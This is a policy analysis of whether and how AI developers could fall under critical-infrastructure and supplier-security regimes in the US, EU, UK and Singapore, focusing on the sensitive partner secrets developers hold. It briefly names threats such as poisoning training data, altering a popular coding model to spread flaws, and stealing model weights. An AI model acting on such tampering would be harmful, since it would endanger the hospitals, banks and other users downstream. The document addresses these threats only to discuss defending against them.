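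President Biden set out the current system in National Security Memorandum 22, signed in April 2024. President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025, but Americans for Responsible Innovation still treated it as the governing directive in August 2026. A president can add a sector by signing another memorandum, without a vote in Congress.

According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, the government can give companies in a critical infrastructure sector real-time threat intelligence, security software and help recovering from attacks, often free of charge. Agencies also consider the sectors when deciding how to use limited resources. Americans for Responsible Innovation would like the intelligence agencies to study threats to AI developers and share the results with the developers where the law allows.

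Naming a critical infrastructure sector imposes almost no security duties by itself. Casinos belong to the commercial facilities sector, but this does not oblige them to protect their customer records any better. The strict duties on banks and nuclear plants come from separate laws and regulators. If AI became the seventeenth sector, Anthropic would get help guarding its store of unfixed software flaws, but it would have no new legal duty to guard it.

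AI developers may already belong to a critical infrastructure sector, because the information technology sector includes data centres and software companies. The main practical change from creating a new sector would therefore be a lead agency and advisory councils that deal only with AI.

### CISA's test for a new sector

In a defence law for 2021, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to review the list of sectors. CISA then proposed four conditions that a new sector should meet:

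1. Its members provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Its disruption would be debilitating for national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage its risks.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that designation offers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation defines the AI sector as everyone whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. Its definition includes chip designers, chip factories, data centres, the power equipment on their sites, the communication links between them, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. These all contribute to one product, so the sector arguably meets the condition of common functions. But a chip factory and a coding assistant face very different threats, and much of this supply chain already belongs to other sectors. A sector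 of only frontier developers would be more coherent, although it might have fewer than ten members.

The evidence that disruption would be debilitating is weaker, because most of it shows that people use AI, not that they would struggle without it. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional programmers used AI tools every day. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, but frontier developers did not supply those older systems. When customers lost Claude in 2026, civilian agencies switched it off within days and the Pentagon spent six months replacing it, with no visible national harm.

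The group's argument about tampering is stronger. Many programs depend on a few models, and those models share much of their training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this an "algorithmic monoculture" and warns that it makes many systems likely to fail in the same way. If an attacker altered one popular coding model, the flaws could spread to hospitals, banks and power companies that had never chosen the same supplier. That would be debilitating, unlike the 19 days without Fable 5. Loss of service may also meet the condition within a few years if customers let AI agents run more of their work.

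Americans for Responsible Innovation compares AI with space and the bioeconomy (industries based on biological technology) to show that existing rules leave a gap. CISA had suggested considering both as sectors, but President Biden added neither in 2024. The group argues that space already had regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission for satellite communications, and that the dangers of biotechnology resembled those in other sectors. AI has no comparable regulator and faces unusual threats, such as the theft of model weights and the poisoning of training data.

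This comparison also weakens the case for the proposal. Officials said at the time that a separate space sector did not make sense because space was already part of so many other sectors. The same is true of AI, and the group's own argument relies on how widely other sectors use it. AI has a larger gap in regulation than space did, but a president could fill it with new rules for the existing information technology sector.

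AI developers most clearly meet the condition on coordination. RAND thought developers would probably need government help to withstand a foreign intelligence service. But the government can provide some of this help without creating a sector. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum-11*, issued on June 5, 2026, Trump directed the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this work could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support.

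### Whether partner knowledge would qualify by itself

The government would find it harder to identify a common function for the sector if it considered only what developers know about their partners, and not the services they sell. Developers collect their partners' secrets while doing other work, not as a service to society. Law firms, cloud companies and the six outside firms that review Anthropic's findings hold similar secrets. A sector based on sensitive knowledge would have to include all of them, or thieves could target the ones it left out.

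Showing a debilitating disruption would also be much harder, because the legal definition depends on "incapacity or destruction". If thieves copied an AI developer's list of flaws in the software of Northgate, the hypothetical supplier of 300 hospitals, the developer would keep working normally and would still have the list. The harm would come later, at the hospitals, which already belong to the healthcare sector. A lawyer could argue that the theft makes the hospitals' incapacity more likely, though the same argument would apply to anyone with a dangerous secret, such as a locksmith.

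The gap in regulation would be easier to show, at least for unfixed flaws, because no American agency is specifically responsible for checking how AI developers guard information about them. The gap is smaller for military secrets, since contractors with access to classified material already have to follow security rules.

Coordination would bring both benefits and risks. A warning that a foreign group was targeting developers' sales software would help any company that kept partners' secrets in it. But coordination can mean giving the government copies of sensitive information. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

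A case based on partner knowledge alone would therefore probably fail, even though a theft could do serious harm. The American framework suits things that can stop working, and theft doesn't stop a secret from being useful to the thief.

### Adding single companies through ANCHOR-CI

The government could include individual AI developers in councils on threats to critical infrastructure without creating a new sector. On July 1, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security launched the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), a system of councils in which companies and officials discuss threats. It replaced CIPAC, which the department had abolished in March 2025.

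ANCHOR-CI has four kinds of council, according to Smart Cities Dive: those for single sectors, for problems that affect several sectors, for industries that span sectors, and for regions. Under CIPAC, industries chose their own representatives. CISA's director now makes the final decision on members, as Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) explains.

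Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that the director can also add individual companies to existing sectors. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* describes this power only as the right to appoint participants to the councils. OpenAI would therefore probably gain a seat at meetings but no new legal status.

A seat could still be worth having. HSToday points out that data-centre operators and advanced technology companies have long lacked a natural place among the 16 sectors. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official suggests that one of the cross-sector councils could deal with AI threats. CISA could set up such a council without waiting for the president to create a sector. However, ANCHOR-CI is set to run for only two years unless the department renews it, and joining it does not oblige members to protect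 anyone's secrets.

### Listing companies whose failure would be catastrophic

A second approach is to single out the most important companies in any sector. In section 9 of Executive Order 13636 (2013), President Obama told the Department of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where one cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The department keeps the list confidential but notifies the companies on it. Those companies get closer attention from the government but no new security duties.

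This approach fits the idea of a single point of failure better than naming a sector does, because officials assess each company by how much would go wrong if it failed. A developer that holds the secrets of 300 suppliers could qualify even if most other AI companies did not. But Obama's order forbids the department to list commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services, which might exclude much of what AI developers sell.

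Officials and experts have since tried to improve on the list. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, proposed a category of "systemically important critical infrastructure". PubKGroup's *CISA Identifying Critical Infrastructure in Advance of Legislation to Regulate It* reports that CISA began to identify companies that fit such a category while Congress was still debating whether to require this. Biden's 2024 memorandum uses the term "systemically important entities", and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to identify such entities in AI.

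CISA's current leaders are moving the same way. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that acting director Nick Andersen said the agency was concentrating on the "crown jewels" of infrastructure instead of whole industries. In June he told CyberScoop and other reporters that CISA would tell companies more specifically which assets they most need to protect. For an AI developer, those assets could include the store of unfixed flaws or the system that holds customers' credentials, and identifying them would be more useful than naming the company.

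### Reporting incidents under CIRCIA

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. The act will require the companies it covers to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect.

In 2024, CISA proposed a rule that would require critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, and it planned more public meetings on the rule for March and April 2026. A lapse in government funding forced CISA to postpone the meetings, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the final rule to be delayed too (*CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). CISA rescheduled the meetings for June 15 to 18 (Federal Register, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, 2026). More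 than four years after Congress passed the law behind the rule, CISA was therefore still collecting comments, and companies did not yet have to report incidents under it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that naming AI a sector would bring developers under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but the law may cover them without a new sector. CISA's 2024 proposed rule would apply to most companies above small-business size in the 16 existing sectors, so it would probably cover OpenAI and Anthropic as information technology companies.

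CIRCIA would be more useful for partner knowledge than the sector designation, because a serious loss of confidential data can count as an incident even if nothing stops working. When a hacker copied discussions from OpenAI's internal forum in 2023, the company told neither the public nor the FBI. Under CIRCIA, it might have had to tell CISA within three days. But the report would go to CISA rather than the partners, so if thieves took Northgate's list of flaws, Northgate would still depend on the developer or CISA to tell it.

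### The "covered frontier model"

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, created a narrower category for AI, the "covered frontier model". The order told agencies to develop a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and a model that scores above a certain threshold falls into the category. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

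A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose which partners receive it early. These partners might be banks or power companies that want to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

Developers do not have to take part. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models, in line with the administration's view that heavy regulation would hold back American AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing of a similar draft in May. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly lobbied against it, and Trump said he did not want a "blocker"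 to the country's lead over China. The May draft set the period of government access at up to 90 days.

Critics disagree about how voluntary the system is. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the system's voluntary nature a fiction. There is some evidence for Thierer's view. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreigners, and Anthropic later agreed to give the government earlier access to some models. A developer that knows the government can do this may not feel free to refuse its requests.

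The system is hard to judge because the administration has kept it secret. The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and notes that it was unclear which models it covered.

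The NSA's test judges what a model can do, so it misses the risk from secrets that partners have shared with the developer. A developer with a mediocre model would have no covered frontier model, even if it held the source code of every large American bank. The order requires confidentiality and protection against insiders when developers share models with the government, but it sets no such rules for the secrets that partners share with developers.

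The routes differ in who makes the decision and in how much they would do for partners.

| Route | Who decides | New duties for a developer | Likely benefit for partners' secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI sector | President | Almost none | Threat warnings and help after a theft |
| Seat on an ANCHOR-CI council | CISA's director | None beyond taking part | Similar warnings, probably sooner |
| List under section 9 | Department of Homeland Security | None | Priority for help, if the developer is eligible |
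| CIRCIA | CISA, under a law from Congress | Reports within 72 hours, once the rule takes effect | The government learns of serious thefts |
| Covered frontier model | NSA's director | None; early access is voluntary | Very little |

### Objections to a new sector

Agencies would probably fight over which of them should lead the sector. Hayden told CyberScoop that attempts to make space a sector had been "as complicated as trying to find an owner". Americans for Responsible Innovation favour CISA for the role because it already works across many sectors and departments. But CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and the president's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. Andersen has told staff that CISA plans to hire more than 300 people.

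The Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, and the Commerce Department have taken larger roles in AI policy. The president could settle the dispute by naming a lead agency. The staff shortage would be harder to fix, because CISA would have to hire people who understand AI away from companies that pay far more.

Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's centre for national risks, expects the government to eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure, but says the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how well they function. This is probably partly because their members differ. A small water company may have nobody to send to a meeting, whereas frontier developers are few and rich, and could organise quickly. But they are also fierce rivals, and one that has just suffered a theft may not want to describe it in front of the others.

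Companies' willingness to talk depends partly on legal protection, and accounts of ANCHOR-CI seem to conflict on what protection it offers. Foundation for Defense of Democracies researchers write that it keeps CIPAC's legal protections, while Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks the old protection against liability. They may be describing different protections. The councils can still meet in private because they remain exempt from the law that opens most federal advisory meetings to the public. Industry representatives worry that a regulator or a court could use their admissions against them.

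Because of such risks, oil and gas companies stopped sharing their cyber working group's findings with the government after CIPAC ended. An AI developer would have similar reasons to stay quiet. If it told a council that someone had copied details of its partners' unfixed flaws, the partners might sue. The former CISA official notes in CyberScoop that exemption from the open-meetings law does not protect records from freedom of information requests, although other exemptions may apply. Congress could solve much of this by protecting companies that report honestly, as long as it did not also excuse careless security.

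*Critical Risks*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that the critical infrastructure framework is a poor basis for regulation. Officials designed the framework after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to gather information from as many industries as possible, so they defined its sectors broadly. CISA's description of the chemical sector includes cosmetics and vehicle paint, and its commercial facilities sector includes hotels and film companies. By CISA's figures, the chemical, commercial facilities and healthcare sectors alone make up more than half of the economy. A rule for AI in "critical infrastructure" could therefore apply to a driverless taxi or a factory robot even if Congress intended it for power stations.

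This is a strong argument against attaching strict rules to the existing sectors. It is weaker against a separate AI sector, which would at least let Congress write rules for AI developers that don't also cover perfume makers. But the sector proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation has part of the same problem, because it also includes chip factories, data centres and communications links. The Mercatus Center proposes a short list of systemically important infrastructure, which would avoid this problem and could include one or two AI developers without the rest of their industry.

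Some critics of AI fear that a designation would make them targets. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, an article in The American Prospect, reports that designation would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about citizens. Unnamed sources told him that the main effect would be more surveillance of people who oppose AI.

The fear has some basis in recent events. In September 2026 the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public activities, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) connects the warning to posts in which Trump traced opposition to AI back to China. The department did not name any protests, so this connection is an inference, though a reasonable one given the timing.

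Supporters want a sector designation mainly to stop hackers and foreign states, and it does not by itself give the police new surveillance powers. But councils discuss physical threats as well as cyberattacks, and a company could describe a planned protest outside its data centre as a physical threat. Because the meetings are private, the protesters might never find out. The government could reduce this danger by limiting what companies share to technical details of attacks and evidence of crimes. Those limits would barely weaken security, since a developer does not need a list of its critics to protect Northgate's source code.

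### The administration's position and proposals for data centres

The administration had not made AI a critical infrastructure sector by late November 2026, when Boguslaw reported that industry groups were still campaigning for it. Andersen has said that CISA sees no need for an AI sector because AI is something that existing infrastructure produces. At an airport security conference covered by GovCIO Media, he said that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", giving data centres and communications as examples. The administration has instead relied on voluntary cooperation, and on orders to individual companies when it disliked what they did.

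Andersen's view would justify measures that cover data centres but not the companies whose models run there. Such measures would address a real danger, since Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation warn that an attack on the special electrical substations that serve an AI data centre could put it out of action for months, and that most of these centres have only short-term backup power. Besides a new sector, the group wants CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, to publish basic security standards for these buildings, and Congress to set up a task force to inspect them.

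Protecting data centres would make a long loss of service less likely, and better security inside the buildings could also help protect model weights. These measures would do much less to protect partner knowledge, which employees and suppliers handle in many other places. None of the known break-ins and leaks at AI developers began with an attack on a data centre. Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's meeting transcripts through ordinary business software, so stronger fences or spare transformers at data centres would not have stopped them.

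## European, British and American rules for suppliers that essential services depend on

Designating a whole industry as a critical infrastructure sector gives its companies almost no new duties. Other laws apply to individual suppliers because banks, hospitals or power companies depend on them, and often let regulators inspect those suppliers. Lawmakers wrote these laws mainly for cloud and IT companies. The laws cover Google, which owns a cloud business, but affect Anthropic and OpenAI mostly through the companies that resell their models.

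### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other EU financial companies since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave any supplier they use for important work. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company providing cloud computing, software or data analytics to a financial company counts as a technology supplier. An AI developer that supplies a bank would therefore count, but the EU directly supervises only the suppliers it designates as critical.

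Three EU agencies, for banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly decide which suppliers to designate as critical under DORA. They consider how badly a large failure of the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace. Under DORA, difficulty of replacement covers both whether another supplier could do the same job and how hard it would be to move to one. One of the agencies then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. The legal text in Springlex's *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022) gives this role to the agency whose financial companies hold the most assets among the supplier's customers. For a developer that served mostly banks, the lead overseer would be the European Banking Authority.

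The lead overseer can demand documents, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A developer with yearly revenue of €36.5 billion could be fined up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

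The overseer cannot fine a supplier for ignoring a recommendation. It can publicise the refusal, and as a last resort national regulators can make banks suspend or end their contracts with the supplier. This threat is weakest against the suppliers DORA is mainly meant to oversee, because a regulator will hesitate to cut banks off from a service they can't replace.

The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology providers on November 18, 2025, based on data from financial companies' registers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (law firm TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*), as well as Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities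 publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*).

Anthropic and OpenAI are not on that list. Google is on it as a cloud provider, so supervision could extend to its Gemini models where banks use them through Google Cloud. The overseers can also ask Amazon how it delivers Claude to a European bank, or ask Microsoft how it delivers OpenAI's models. They can't inspect Anthropic or OpenAI as critical suppliers unless they add those companies to the list, which they must update every year.

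### An AI developer with ten large banks

Suppose an AI developer serves ten of the EU's largest banks, five directly and five through a cloud provider. Suppose also that the EU has about 5,000 banks and that these ten hold about 40% of all bank assets. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out how the agencies would decide whether the developer is critical. They start with numerical tests. A supplier must pass all of them before the agencies judge how much harm its failure would do.

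A bank counts in these tests only if the supplier's service supports a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. Checking payments for fraud would probably qualify, but summarising meetings would not. In this example, all ten banks use the developer's model to check payments.

| Test | Threshold | Result for the developer |
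|---|---|---|
| Share of customers | 10% of all EU financial companies of one kind, such as banks | Fails, with 0.2% of banks |
| Share of assets | 10% of the assets held by companies of that kind | Passes, with 40% |
| Important banks | One globally important bank, three nationally important ones, or one of these with a very high score | Passes |
| Other important institutions | One systemic exchange, clearing house or similar body, or three other systemic non-banks | Fails, because it serves only banks |
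| Substitutability | 10% of companies of one kind have no alternative, or would find it very hard to switch | Fails, with at most 0.2% of banks |

The developer doesn't meet the threshold, even though banks with 40% of the assets depend on it. Counting each bank's licensed subsidiaries separately would raise its number of customers, but probably not to the 500 banks it needs.

The result here is the same whether or not the agencies count the five banks that use the model through a cloud provider. With only the five direct customers, the developer would still pass the test on assets, at about 20% if the ten banks are similar in size, and fail the same three tests. Indirect customers would matter if there were hundreds of them. If a company that runs the computer systems of 600 small savings banks built the model into its fraud software, and the agencies counted those banks, the developer would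 serve 610 banks, or 12.2%. It would also pass the test on substitutability if at least 500 of them would find it very hard to switch.

A few customers of a less common type could have the same effect. The EU has only about 15 clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. If the developer also served two systemically important clearing houses that held a tenth of the sector's assets and could not easily switch suppliers, it would pass every numerical test. Whether it passes therefore depends much more on what kinds of institution use its model, and for what, than on how much money they hold.

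To decide, the agencies would need to know which institutions use the model, for which functions, and how long each would take to replace it. The registers should contain most of this information for the five direct customers, but the other five might list only the cloud provider. The regulation requires the agencies to assess subcontractors too, but a bank can list only the subcontractors it knows about, and the cloud provider might describe the developer as a company whose software it licenses. Estimates of switching time are also unreliable until someone tries to switch, as the Pentagon found with Claude.

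None of the tests measures what the developer knows. If the ten banks stopped using the model to check payments and used it only to search their own software for flaws, the developer would hold more dangerous secrets. But its share of customers might fall to zero, because a bank can keep operating without the search. The developer could ask to be designated, but it would have to demonstrate its importance under the same criteria (Springlex, 2025).

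### Britain's critical third parties

The UK has a similar regime for finance but no 10% thresholds. The Treasury can designate a supplier if it thinks the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The developer with ten large banks as customers could therefore qualify in the UK even though it would not in the EU.

The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply investment software, market data and payment services (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Google is again the only frontier developer covered, through its cloud business.

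The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee these suppliers jointly. They can demand information, order an expert review and direct a supplier to act, and they can restrict its work for financial firms if it breaks the rules. Their oversight covers only the services that the financial system depends on. For example, a regulator could examine how Google Cloud runs a bank's payment system, but not Google's unrelated services.

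### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Outside finance, the British government is seeking similar powers over suppliers to energy, transport, health, water and digital services through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which in early December 2026 was close to becoming law but still before Parliament. The government introduced the bill in November 2025 and the House of Commons passed it on June 16, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the House of Lords' changes on November 24, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' response on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Many of the bill's duties will also need further regulations before they apply.

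The bill would let regulators designate a "critical supplier" if a cyber incident there could interrupt an essential service and seriously affect the economy or daily life. Slaughter and May's *NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK's critical suppliers* reports that officials intend to set high thresholds and cover only "tier 1" suppliers, meaning those that deal directly with the essential service. If Northgate, the hypothetical maker of medication software, sold to 300 British hospitals, regulators could designate it. The AI developer whose model Northgate uses would be a second-tier supplier and would not be covered, even if every drug order passed through its model.

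Elle Smith's opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) argues that a developer could become a critical supplier whenever an energy company or data centre uses its model, even an open-weight model that anyone can download. This seems too broad. If a power company rented a model directly from OpenAI, OpenAI would be a tier 1 supplier, but a company that uses Claude through Amazon or downloads an open-weight model might have no contract with the developer.

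A developer might also qualify as a managed service provider. *What are the key areas of focus*, by the trade association techUK, defines this as a company that provides ongoing management of a customer's computer systems and has access to them. A developer whose agent maintained a hospital's servers every night could fit the definition, but one whose agent only answered staff questions would not. The bill would cover such providers without singling each one out, and the government expects it to add 900 to 1,100 of them, according to Solicitors Journal's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

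The UK government also proposed an amendment on October 19 that would give it powers to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules and consultation will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, which also reported the amendment. Smith, who objects to the amendment, says it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models.

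Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that amendments from August would let British ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier's products, without naming the supplier publicly or sending it the order. An AI developer might then lose customers without knowing why, whereas Anthropic knew that the Pentagon had excluded it and could challenge the decision in court.

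### Whether NIS2 reaches AI developers

NIS2, an EU directive from 2022, sets security rules for 18 sectors, including energy, health and digital infrastructure. It generally applies to medium and large companies in those sectors without anyone having to designate them. It has no separate category for AI developers, but would most likely cover them as providers of a "cloud computing service". That category covers on-demand remote access to shared computing resources and includes software that customers use online.

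A model that customers rent over the internet fits this description fairly well, but one they download and run themselves does not. Parts of a developer's business might also fit other categories. For example, a chatbot that searches the web could count as an online search engine, and an agent that manages a company's network could make the developer a managed service provider, as in Britain.

NIS2 requires large cloud providers to manage their cyber risks, including those from their own suppliers. They must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a large developer, this maximum is about four times the most that DORA's daily fines could total.

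However, NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which were due by October 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have their main EU offices in Dublin, so Ireland would probably supervise them. Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026) reports that the Irish cabinet approved publication of the bill to carry out NIS2 only in 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

### The Bank Service Company Act

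In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets the Federal Reserve and other federal bank regulators examine work that a supplier does for a bank as if the bank were doing it itself. Nobody has to designate the supplier first. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever is earlier.

Congress wrote the Bank Service Company Act with sorting cheques and posting interest in mind, but the act also covers "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Regulators have long applied it to data processing and online banking. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia.

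The act could probably cover an AI developer whose model reconciles a bank's accounts or scores its loans, because this is clerical or statistical work. It is less clear whether the act covers a coding assistant, which helps the bank write software but does no banking work itself. If the bank rents the model through Amazon, examiners would start with Amazon and might have to show that the developer is also performing a service for the bank. Examiners keep their findings confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they have already examined an AI developer.

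Even where the act applies, it covers only work done for banks. Examiners could ask how the developer protects a bank's loan files, but they would have a much weaker claim to inspect Anthropic's list of unfixed flaws in open-source software, even though banks use that software too.

### How well the rules cover stolen secrets

These laws deal well with loss of service, at least for the customers they cover. A bank with a tested plan for leaving its supplier is better prepared for a shutdown like Fable 5's. The laws deal less well with stolen secrets. DORA's overseers check how a designated supplier protects the confidentiality of data, but they choose which suppliers to supervise by how much harm an interruption would do. They would therefore not check a developer that holds a great deal of information about banks but would be easy to replace.

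The laws also differ in whether customers would hear about a theft that did not interrupt the service.

| Law | Does it cover Anthropic or OpenAI? | Would customers hear of the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Not on the first list | Probably, since overseers check that designated suppliers report serious incidents |
| UK critical third parties regime | Not designated by November 17, 2026 | Yes, if it could seriously harm the confidentiality of firms' data |
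| UK bill | Not yet law; possibly as a critical supplier or managed service provider | Yes for managed services; unsettled for critical suppliers |
| NIS2 | Probably, as a cloud service | Not always, although the authorities would |
| Bank Service Company Act | Possibly, for some work | Not under the main federal notification rule |

The gap is clearest in the American rules. Under a federal rule in force since 2022, a supplier must alert its bank customers when a computer security incident has disrupted its service for four hours or more, or is likely to. Thieves can copy a bank's source code in minutes without disrupting the service, and this rule would not require the supplier to warn the bank, although the bank's contract or another law might.

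The UK bill comes closer to what partners need. Business Quarter reports that it would extend reporting to significant security breaches that have not interrupted a service. Managed service providers would have to identify the customers an incident was likely to have harmed and keep them informed. But the duties of critical suppliers depend on later regulations. One submission of written evidence to the UK Parliament criticised the bill for allowing suppliers to be designated as critical "without corresponding baseline duties".

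None of these laws fully covers the information that AI developers hold about third parties. If thieves stole a description of a flaw in a small open-source program from an AI developer, the financial rules would not entitle the program's maintainers to a warning, because they are not a bank or a power company. The British rules apply only to specific services, so they could also exclude the sales and personnel systems through which Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's business contacts. To protect this information, a regulator would have to cover every system where the developer keeps it, including those that no bank relies on.

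### Industry's objections and the regulators' replies

The suppliers' complaint about duplication has some merit. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg are on both the EU's first list and the British one, so each will answer similar questions from two sets of supervisors. Bloomberg's European director, Constantin Cotzias, said after the British designation that "a coherent global approach will be key", as Wraight reports. A developer could face audits by its bank customers as well as these inspections, because banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers.

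Regulators say they have tried to make the rules compatible. The British authorities designed their regime to work alongside the EU's DORA and the American Bank Service Company Act, and the law firm Slaughter and May reports that officials want the new British bill to match EU rules where practicable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal through which companies could report an incident under several EU laws at once. The portal would reduce paperwork, but companies would still have to meet each law's requirements.

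DORA makes critical suppliers pay for their own supervision. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that British regulators are still deciding how to recover their costs and want views by January 19, 2027. The regulators argue that the burden is proportionate because the Treasury will designate few suppliers and oversight covers only certain services. Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, gave the main reason for accepting the cost: when one supplier serves thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", as International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* reports. That is a good argument for supervising Amazon's cloud, but it will apply to an AI developer only once many firms would struggle to work without its models.

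Smith objects that regulation slows the arrival of new models that Britain needs for its own defence. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The figures do not show that supplier rules caused the delays. The UK bill was not in force, and neither DORA nor the British financial regime requires approval before a developer releases a model. Still, a small country that imposes strict rules on a foreign developer runs some risk of being served last.

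Duplicate inspections may also increase the risk of theft, because each regulator's report would describe where a developer keeps its partners' secrets and which defences are weak. Gold Eagle's copies of flaw reports might add to the risk of theft in the same way. Regulators could limit the risk by inspecting jointly and keeping one closely guarded report, which would also address much of the industry's complaint about cost.

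## Rules for companies that hold sensitive information

DORA and similar laws may not cover a company that holds dangerous secrets but is easy to replace. In 2024 Singapore's parliament passed a law aimed at such companies. The United States has long had rules for contractors that hold military secrets, and the EU, California and New York have recently passed laws on the most capable AI models. Each of these laws and rules covers part of what an AI developer holds.

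### Singapore's entities of special cybersecurity interest

The Parliament of Singapore's *Cybersecurity (Amendment) Bill* (2024) lets the Commissioner of Cybersecurity designate an organisation as an "entity of special cybersecurity interest" if it stores sensitive information on computers it controls. Information is sensitive if its disclosure would significantly harm Singapore's defence, foreign relations, economy, public health, public safety or public order. An organisation that holds no such information can still qualify if disrupting its work would do the same kind of harm.

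Puthucheary (2024), in *Opening Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the 2nd Reading*, gave universities as an example. In 2019 the Australian National University discovered that intruders had accessed nearly two decades of personal records on its students and staff. Australian officials feared that a foreign state would use the records to recruit informants, a harm that does not require disrupting the university's teaching.

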